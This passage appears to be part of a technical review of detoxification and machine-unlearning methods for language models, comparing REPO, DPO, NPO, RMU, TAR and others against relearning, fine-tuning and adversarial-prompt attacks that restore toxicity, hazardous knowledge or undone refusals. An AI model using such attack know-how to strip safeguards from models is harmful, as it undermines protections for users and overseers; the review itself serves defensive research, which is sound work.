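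In the sentiment experiment, the classifier used in training ended up predicting race no better than chance, with an accuracy of 49.0 per cent. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on its hidden states. The new classifier reached 56.0 per cent, and the one in the experiment on mentions reached 63.1 per cent. Without any attempt to hide race, the accuracies were 64.5 and 71.5 per cent, so the training had removed some of the information but far from all of it.

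The old and new classifiers had the same design, so the old one cannot have failed for lack of capacity. It more likely failed because it had to learn from hidden states that kept changing, while the new one trained on fixed states. Training against five classifiers at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8 per cent in the sentiment experiment, but with ten classifiers, the network could not learn its main task. Larger classifiers helped in some experiments and not in others.

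Elazar later co-wrote a paper questioning some of these results, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019). It found that classifiers trained to recover gender and age did little better than guessing on most new samples, such as blogs, hotel reviews and other tweets. The classifiers had apparently learned accidental patterns in one collection of tweets. They also did little better than guessing when the networks had no adversarial training, so those networks may have held little general information about gender or age to remove. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg's new classifier had reached 59.7 per cent on 166,000 unseen tweets.

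Later work on other erasure methods is consistent with the race results. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from word vectors by training against one type of classifier at a time. The accuracy of one type fell from over 99 per cent to an average of 59 per cent, but a neural network with a single hidden layer still identified gender 97 per cent of the time.

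Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, compared several newer erasure methods on BERT, including one that fine-tunes the model against a classifier. When BERT had already been fine-tuned for its main task, even the best of these methods left race or gender detectable at 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method reduced detection to roughly chance by minimising a general measure of statistical dependence instead of training against one classifier. It edits hidden states after the model has produced them, so it would need adapting to detoxify a text generator.

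The obvious test for REPO would be to freeze a detoxified model and train new, larger classifiers on its hidden states at every layer, since REPO's own classifier uses only the last one. Following Barrett and colleagues, researchers should score the classifiers on pairs held out from all the training and on abuse written by people. If the classifiers could still detect toxicity, REPO would not have erased the information, though even if they failed, it might remain in a form that was hard to learn.

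Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues do not report this test, but the SURE study included a similar one. It checked whether new nearest-neighbour classifiers could separate forgotten pictures from unseen ones using the network's hidden states. Of the unlearning methods compared, SURE's results were closest to those of a retrained network.

One test undoes the average shift in the hidden states by removing one direction per layer. On GPT-2 Medium, this raised REPO's RealToxicity score from 0.206 to 0.308, restoring a third of the toxicity that REPO had removed. The share was about the same for DPO and NPO. Because the test did not change the weights or show the model new examples, the ability to write toxic text must have survived REPO. On Gemma-2B, REPO's score barely moved, from 0.215 to 0.217, and the other methods' scores also barely changed.

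### Which parts of REPO matter

The researchers tested simpler versions of the training on GPT-2 Small. The PairToxicity scores in this table are for the toxic half, and perplexity is measured on WikiText-2.

| Training | PairToxicity | RealToxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.282 | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Nontoxic text only | 0.237 | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE-style objective | 0.202 | 0.375 | 34.0 |
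| REPO, one-layer classifier | 0.136 | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO, two-layer classifier | 0.102 | 0.191 | 28.2 |

The version trained only on nontoxic text was meant to show how much of REPO's effect comes from its retain loss. But it used cross-entropy, the ordinary language-modelling loss, which trains the model to predict the exact words of the nontoxic continuations. REPO's retain loss is the KL divergence from the original model. This is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, so the retain loss alone would have barely changed the weights. The fall in toxicity under REPO therefore depends on the erasure loss, which makes the case for that loss stronger than the table suggests.

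The retain loss probably explains why REPO did so little damage to the model's predictions on neutral text. SURE's original retain loss is also cross-entropy. If the SURE-style version kept it, the gap between that version and REPO reflects at least two changes, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

Gemma-2B also kept its general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 41.8 per cent before REPO and 42.2 per cent after. But MMLU doesn't test whether the model can still recognise abuse, and completely erasing the features of toxicity at the last layer ought to make that harder.

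The classifier's second layer had a large effect. A one-layer classifier can only compare a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers with a threshold. Once toxic and nontoxic states have the same average, it can do no better than guess, even if the toxic states form a ring around the nontoxic ones. A two-layer classifier can learn to detect such a ring, so the model has to remove more of the difference between toxic and nontoxic states.

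With the one-layer classifier, REPO was only about as good as NPO, which scored 0.139 on PairToxicity and 0.24 on RealToxicity. REPO's lead over NPO on this model therefore came almost entirely from the second layer. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues still argue that this is a standard effect of classifier depth and doesn't change their explanation of how REPO works. A third layer or more hidden units might reduce toxicity further, or might make training unstable, as stronger classifiers sometimes did for Elazar and Goldberg.

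In another variant, the classifier received the average hidden state of a short stretch of text instead of a single token's. An average can look harmless when only one word in the stretch is toxic. On a sample prompt, the single-token version changed the model's hidden states mainly at toxic words, while the averaged version also changed them at surrounding words. The researchers say the averaged version also gave a worse balance between detoxification and performance on ordinary text, but they give no scores.

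### What changed inside the model

REPO changed GPT-2's weights considerably more than DPO or NPO did, especially from the middle layers onwards. The researchers attribute this to the classifier's position at the last layer, which concentrates the training signal there. REPO's learning rate on GPT-2 was also two to five times that of DPO and NPO, which may have contributed, because a higher rate generally moves the weights further.

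To see where the hidden states had changed, they calculated 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and detoxified models' states at each layer and token. On the sample prompt, REPO's changes were mostly in the later layers and on the toxic tokens, and the tokens next to them changed little. DPO and NPO made smaller, more widely spread changes. Circuit breakers altered whole layers, while RMU's changes were scattered across tokens and layers.

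The evidence about individual neurons covers all the toxic sequences, not just one. As in the earlier work on DPO, the researchers compared each neuron's value vector with a probe's toxic direction, then measured how much the neuron's activations had changed. With REPO, DPO and NPO, the biggest changes were in neurons that point most strongly towards toxicity or away from it. The neurons that point towards toxicity changed much more with REPO than with the other two methods.

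But REPO hardly changed the neurons' key and value vectors. Among the 2,000 neurons most aligned with toxicity, these vectors kept a cosine similarity very close to 1 with the originals. REPO reduced the similarity slightly more than DPO and NPO did for the most toxic neurons, but the researchers call the difference very subtle. The toxic value vectors that survive DPO therefore seem to survive REPO as well. REPO mainly changed how strongly these neurons respond, which is closer to suppression than the word "erasure" implies.

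The paper describes the size of REPO's weight changes inconsistently. One appendix links REPO's robustness to its larger weight changes, and the next says that REPO detoxifies mainly through activations "rather than large weight updates". The second appendix also calls the method SURE in several places, apparently by mistake. Both descriptions can be partly right, because DPO's changes are so tiny that REPO's can be much larger and still be small compared with the weights.

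### Do these changes explain the robustness?

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues conclude that REPO resists attacks because its edits are precise and reach the deeper layers. Their measurements show that the edits and the resistance occur together, but not that the edits cause the resistance.

The depth of the changes alone doesn't explain the results well. Circuit breakers and RMU also changed mainly the later layers, yet the GPT-2 Medium models they produced had the two highest toxicity scores after fine-tuning on toxic examples. Precision fits the results better, since neither method concentrated its changes on toxic tokens. However, the methods also differ in their losses, their learning rates and how much toxicity they removed, any of which could affect how the models respond to an attack.

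The researchers do not report two experiments that could have tested their explanation. The first is to attack the variants of REPO. If precision matters, the variant with averaged text should relearn toxicity faster than the standard one, even when both start from the same toxicity score. The second is to train DPO at a higher learning rate until its weight changes are as large as REPO's. If that made DPO as robust as REPO, the size of the edits would explain the robustness better than their location.

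The best evidence that REPO did more than make abuse unlikely is its resistance to an adversarial prompt attack, which searches for text to put before the prompt that makes the detoxified model's hidden states resemble the original's. On GPT-2 Medium, the attack raised the RealToxicity score from 0.224 to 0.660 for the model detoxified with DPO and from 0.230 to 0.347 for NPO, but only from 0.206 to 0.208 for REPO. Together with the result of removing one direction per layer, this suggests that the remaining toxicity was hard to elicit with a prompt but easier to elicit by changing the hidden states directly.

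### The researchers' replies to objections

In an appendix of expected questions, the paper's authors respond to the objection that their models are too small. They say that their detailed analysis would have taken too much compute on models with 13 billion parameters or more. They also argue that REPO should be easy to scale because it needs only the hidden states and a small classifier, and that it behaved consistently on GPT-2 and Gemma.

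Cost is a reasonable explanation for limiting the detailed analysis, but it doesn't explain why the paper tests robustness only on small models. The researchers could have detoxified and attacked a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters without studying every layer. The paper points out that RMU and circuit breakers were also first validated on smaller models, but RMU's original tests already included one with 7 billion parameters. Even if the method is easy to apply to a large model, it may not work on one. Such a model may represent abuse in more varied ways, which a classifier with 16 hidden units could miss.

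They defend using Perspective as the only toxicity detector by arguing that the changes to neurons and layers show that REPO "changes the model itself, not just a metric", which they regard as a stronger guarantee than any particular detector's scores. But RMU also changed the model itself, and left GPT-2 Small writing gibberish. Internal changes can't show that people would find the output less abusive, and the toxic direction used to interpret those changes came from Jigsaw's labelled comments. Human ratings of a few hundred outputs would have been more useful.

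Their reply about artificial training data is more convincing. They cite the advantage of matched prompts and point out that REPO also worked on prompts from the web. GPT-2 Small's RealToxicity score fell from 0.512 to 0.191, which is good evidence that the model learned more than the style of one dataset.

Some of REPO's training may still have gone into removing traces of how GPT-2 generated the toxic half of each pair. Researchers could check this by generating both halves with the same steering method, one steered towards abuse and the other towards a harmless quality such as politeness. If REPO worked as well or better on those pairs, the artificial data would be much less concerning.

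## Other methods for making unlearning last

Several other methods make unlearned material harder to bring back, but most also make the model worse at other tasks. Researchers have tested them mainly on facts, hazardous knowledge and images, so claims about how well they would work on toxicity are largely inferences. A developer training a new model can instead filter the training data, though this probably protects less well against toxicity than against dangerous facts.

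### Moving the weights further from the original

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of unlearned image classifiers that would predict whether the forgotten pictures came back. The simplest candidate was the straight-line (L2) distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ:

‖θᵤ − θ₀‖ = √(Σᵢ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²).

The methods that were easiest to reverse, including circuit breakers, had changed the weights only a little, while those that resisted relearning better had generally changed them more.

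The second candidate was linear mode connectivity. The researchers blended the two sets of weights as (1 − *a*)θ₀ + *a*θᵤ and measured accuracy as *a* went from 0 to 1. When they blended the original network with a retrained one, accuracy collapsed partway between the two. The more resistant unlearning methods also produced this drop, but SCRUB, one of the easiest to reverse, did not.

They then designed three methods to separate the unlearned network from the original:

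- Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes the network on the retain set.
- Distance regularisation trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-based fine-tuning trains on the retain set while raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, which creates a barrier.

The first two methods resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. The third was less effective on CIFAR-10, although it created a larger barrier than the other methods. It had moved the weights relatively little, so Siddiqui and colleagues consider the distance the weights move a more reliable predictor of resistance to relearning than the size of the barrier.

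The table shows the trade-offs of this resistance. It compares weight distortion with weight decay, an older method that fine-tunes on the retain set while shrinking the weights. The attack fine-tuned the models on the retain set.

| Method and length of unlearning | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on forgotten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 epoch | 93.8% → 93.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Weight decay, 100 epochs | 88.2% → 92.8% | 41.8% → 66.1% |
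| Weight distortion, 1 epoch | 84.5% → 90.1% | 43.5% → 61.1% |
| Weight distortion, 100 epochs | 86.0% → 89.6% | 45.8% → 58.6% |

After one epoch of weight decay the network had forgotten nothing, so its accuracy of 93.8 per cent is a fair guide to normal performance. Weight distortion lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points, and the attack happened to restore about half of that. One epoch of distortion gave nearly as much resistance as a hundred. But a retrained network stayed just below 50 per cent on the forgotten pictures, so some information about them had probably survived the noise.

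REPO's results fit the distance hypothesis, because it moved GPT-2's weights further than DPO and NPO did and resisted relearning better. Nobody seems to have tried the three new methods on toxicity. Weight distortion would be easy to test on GPT-2, but noise strong enough to remove abusive output might also ruin the model's writing.

### Choosing which weights to change

*Distance Is Not Enough* argues that robustness depends more on which weights move than on how far they move. In one experiment, researchers added random noise to the feed-forward weights of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. This moved the weights almost as far as the paper's own unlearning method did (404 compared with 443). Distance alone would therefore suggest that the noisy model was robust, even though it still answered 56.2 per cent of hazardous computer-security questions correctly, compared with 58.3 per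 cent before the noise was added.

This is a good objection to using distance as a predictor. It is a weaker objection to weight distortion as a method, because Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on the retain set after adding the noise, and their networks did forget.

The proposed alternative is the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG). Let *W*ᵢⱼ be the original weight from input *j* to output *i* in some layer, and let *f*ⱼ and *r*ⱼ be the typical size of that input on forget and retain text. The weight's importance for each kind of text is

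*F*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| *f*ⱼ / (*r*ⱼ + ε) and *R*ᵢⱼ = |*W*ᵢⱼ| *r*ⱼ / (*f*ⱼ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If *D* contains the squared change in every weight, then

FRAG = cos(*F*, *D*) − cos(*R*, *D*),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The gap is large when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter for forget text and has spared those that matter for retain text.

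Such changes should last because the gradient for a weight is proportional to its input. If the attacker's text rarely activates that input, fine-tuning can hardly change the weight. The argument is weaker when the attacker trains on forget text, which does activate the input.

The researchers tested the measure on 30 Llama models that had unlearned facts about invented authors, using an attack with both forget and retain text. The rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the models made by the paper's own method, the correlations were −0.74 for the gap and −0.10 for distance.

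However, the gap does not distinguish well between methods that make small changes to a large number of weights. NPO and RMU both scored close to zero, although far more knowledge returned with RMU. DPO and NPO changed GPT-2 in this way, and REPO probably did too, with somewhat larger changes, so the gap might not explain why REPO lasted longer.

The paper's unlearning method, forget–retain pruning (FRP), sets about 3 per cent of the feed-forward weights to zero. Within each row of a weight matrix, it removes those with the highest score

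*S*ᵢⱼ = rank(*F*ᵢⱼ) − β rank(*R*ᵢⱼ) + λ rank(|*W*ᵢⱼ|).

A larger β better protects weights that are important for the retain text, while λ favours removing large weights, because this has more effect. The table shows extraction strength on the smaller Llama model before and after the combined attack. General performance, measured before the attack, is a combined score for what the model was supposed to keep.

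| Model | Extraction strength | General performance |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.596 |
| FRP, β = 0 | 0.055 → 0.104 | 0.384 |
| FRP, β = 0.15 | 0.099 → 0.201 | 0.494 |
| NPO | 0.126 → 0.331 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 → 0.742 | 0.561 |

With β at 0.15, FRP preserved about as much general performance as NPO, and the model relearned much less of what it had unlearned. FRP still failed against longer relearning attacks. In a separate test, ten epochs of the attack raised the FRP model's score to 0.752, compared with 0.365 for a retrained model.

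FRP worked less well on the large Qwen model. It reduced accuracy on the security questions from 58.3 to 42.9 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the model had kept much of the knowledge that FRP was meant to remove. It also lowered the MMLU score from 78.8 to 66.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on retain text did not restore the lost knowledge.

Pruning may work less well for removing toxicity than for removing facts. Toxic and nontoxic continuations share a prompt and many ordinary words, so there may be few inputs that are active for only one kind. DPO's effect on toxicity also came from small shifts across the whole network, which suggests that no small set of weights produces the behaviour.

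### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, made attacks part of the training. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts from a model that has already unlearned something and repeats these steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how confidently the attacked copy predicts hazardous text.
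3. Update the model itself so that the same attack would leave it less confident.
4. In the same update, use a retain loss to preserve its other abilities.

If θ is the model's weights, training minimises

λ₁ E[*L*_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ *L*_retain(θ),

where E is an average over different attacks and the two λs set the balance. Tracing exactly how each starting weight affects the result of an attack would be very expensive. TAR therefore calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights.

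The choice of *L*_resist mattered a lot. When it rewarded wrong predictions, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. When it rewarded uncertainty instead, the model eventually blocked the simulated attack at every step.

The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with up to 26 attacks per subject, typically 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on hazardous questions before the attacks and the average accuracy after them.

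| Subject | Original | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% |

In biology, the attacks restored 86 per cent of what RMU had removed but only 17 per cent of what TAR had. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by about 11 percentage points. Some attacks still succeeded against it, especially those that used LoRA-style fine-tuning or learning rates unlike the ones in training.

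Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect a chat model's refusals, a closer case because refusing, like toxicity, is a behaviour. The gain was much smaller here: after fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time with TAR and 72.5 per cent without it. TAR also lowered a rating of the model's conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Tang and Khanna's hardened models, which were also trained against simulated attacks, withstood ten deceptive examples but not twenty-five.

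Siddiqui and colleagues found that TAR added no resistance to image networks that had unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breakers or weight distortion. Distance regularisation, also applied as a second stage, substantially improved the resistance of the SCRUB and circuit-breaker networks. TAR may have failed partly because the attack was long. If the batch size was 128, as it was in the original training, ten passes over roughly 50,000 images come to about 3,900 updates, far more than 500.

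### Preparing for any small change to the weights

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, avoid simulating a whole attack. They assume that the attacker adds some small change δ to the weights, and train the model to keep forgetting under the worst such change:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ρ} *L*_forget(θ + δ) + λ *L*_retain(θ).

The number ρ limits the size of the change. To a first approximation, the worst change follows the gradient of the forget loss, so each training step can estimate it cheaply. The objective then becomes roughly

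*L*_forget(θ) + ρ‖∇*L*_forget(θ)‖ + λ *L*_retain(θ).

Sharpness-aware minimisation, originally developed to help models generalise, adds a term that penalises steepness in the forget loss. If this loss is nearly flat around the unlearned model, a small change to the weights in any direction should restore little of the toxic behaviour.

Fan and colleagues report that it consistently improved resistance on hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that it improved resistance inconsistently and often damaged the model's other abilities. Its attacks ran for up to 100 epochs, whereas the attack that Fan and colleagues use to motivate their work ran for one epoch on 20 to 60 examples. A long attack can move the weights well beyond the radius ρ that the training covers, which may explain the disagreement.

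*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses fine-tuning for ordinary purposes. It adds a penalty based on the gradient of the loss on a fine-tuning dataset, to make the unlearned model less sensitive to such training. The dataset can be school mathematics problems, news articles or other material unrelated to what was forgotten. The researchers suggest that using one dataset may be enough to protect against fine-tuning on others.

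For toxicity, this approach would make most sense in chat models, which often become more toxic after harmless fine-tuning. The detoxified GPT-2 and Gemma models barely became more toxic after such fine-tuning. Neither this approach nor sharpness-aware training is designed to stop a model from learning abusive language from scratch from toxic examples.

### Making changes that are slow to reverse

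Fine-tuning quickly reverses changes along the directions in which hidden states vary most. Minor component unlearning, the method from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, therefore removes those directions from the calculation. If **v**₀ is the direction of the average hidden state on forget text and **v**₁ to **v**_{K−1} are the directions of greatest variation, the unlearning loss uses

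**h**′ = **h** − Σₖ (**h** · **v**ₖ) **v**ₖ

instead of the full hidden state **h**. The training then has to do its work in the remaining directions.

Minor component unlearning helped only a little when used with RMU, lowering accuracy on computer-security questions after an attack from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent. It helped much more when combined with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which also removes the dominant directions from the weight updates. There it lowered accuracy after the attack from 50.5 to 43.3 per cent.

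A control experiment supports the explanation. When CIR was combined with another unlearning loss, accuracy after the attack was 31.6 per cent with the 32 dominant directions removed and 37.6 per cent with 32 random directions removed. The method also resisted an attacker who trained the model to reproduce the original's internal activations better than the alternatives did. That attacker needs a copy of the original model, so this is mainly a stress test.

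The tests cover hazardous knowledge and the dates of historical events. An obvious test on toxicity would be to add the method to circuit breakers, which had the worst relearning result on GPT-2 Medium.

### Unlearning in layers

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suspect that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Fine-tuning on any part of the set would then switch it off for everything. They try to create several mechanisms by splitting the forget set into groups, such as A, B and C:

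1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C.
3. Unlearn all three.

Relearning C should remove only the suppression added in the third stage, so A should stay suppressed by the first two. The researchers tested this by unlearning hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, using RMU at each stage. They then fine-tuned the model on one group, either as multiple-choice questions or as ordinary text on the subject, and measured its accuracy on another.

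| Relearned → tested | RMU, questions | Layered, questions | RMU, text | Layered, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B → A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A → C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

Relearning C from questions left accuracy on A close to guessing. Relearning from ordinary text was a stronger attack and removed much of the advantage. The protection also worked in only one direction, so an attacker with examples from group A recovered slightly more of C than under standard RMU. Qian and colleagues add that the method needs careful tuning at every stage and becomes harder to use as the number of groups grows.

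A developer could divide toxicity into threats, profanity and attacks on identity, and have the model unlearn threats first. Someone who then fine-tuned the model on profanity might not bring back the threats. But the groups would overlap, and in the paper's small synthetic experiments, overlap made relearning easier. An attacker could also train the model on threats directly.

### Replacing the answer gently

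*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduces JensUn, which trains a model to answer forgotten questions with "No idea". The first term of its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions and this answer. The second term uses the same measure to keep the model's predictions on retain questions close to the original model's.

This divergence makes training start gently. If the model gives a word in the new answer probability *q*, the size of the gradient is

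*q*(1 − *q*) ln((1 + *q*)/*q*),

compared with 2(1 − *q*) for the more usual KL divergence. When *q* is 0.001, these are about 0.007 and 2. Large early updates can do lasting damage to the model's other abilities, so the gentle start allows longer unlearning.

Singh and colleagues tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 100 questions about little-known historical events. They reworded each question many times and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every version. The original model knew 76 per cent of the facts by this standard. The table shows how many it still knew after unlearning and after fine-tuning on two kinds of harmless data.

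| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| KL divergence, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |

The longer JensUn run made the forgetting last, whereas in Tang and Khanna's experiment longer unlearning made QwQ's deception slightly easier to restore. JensUn also did well when the attacker had some of the forgotten material. When the model was fine-tuned on two of the five historical topics, it knew 5 per cent of the facts about the other three after 200 steps and 15 per cent after 1,000.

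"No idea" works as a reply to a question but reads oddly as the continuation of an encyclopedia sentence, so a developer detoxifying a model like GPT-2 could use the nontoxic continuation as the replacement. The gentler loss might still help, but the strong results on facts may not extend to toxicity, because an attacker's toxic examples demonstrate the behaviour itself.

### Filtering the training data

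A developer could also remove toxic text from the data before training, which would leave much less toxic behaviour to unlearn. This requires training a new model, which is too expensive a way to repair most existing ones.

Retrained models give some idea of how well filtering can work. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, the model that had never seen the forgotten facts scored only 0.071 after the combined attack, lower than any unlearned model. That is close to a best case for filtering, because the facts were about invented authors and the researchers knew exactly which examples to leave out. Toxic language appears in many forms throughout web text, and any automatic filter will miss some of it.

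Filtering should protect well against harmless fine-tuning, since the model would have little hidden toxicity to restore. It would probably be much weaker against toxic examples, because the model would still have learned most of the words used in abuse. Even Rosati and colleagues' Llama with random weights learned to produce harmful text from 1,000 examples, and a model that already writes fluently would presumably need fewer.

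Filtering could also make a model worse at recognising abuse, which it needs to do to moderate comments or help someone who has received a threat. Developers could keep documents that quote or discuss abuse and remove those that are themselves abusive, but that distinction is harder to automate than a toxicity score. Because of Perspective's biases, a filter based on it would also remove harmless writing by some of the people detoxification is meant to protect.
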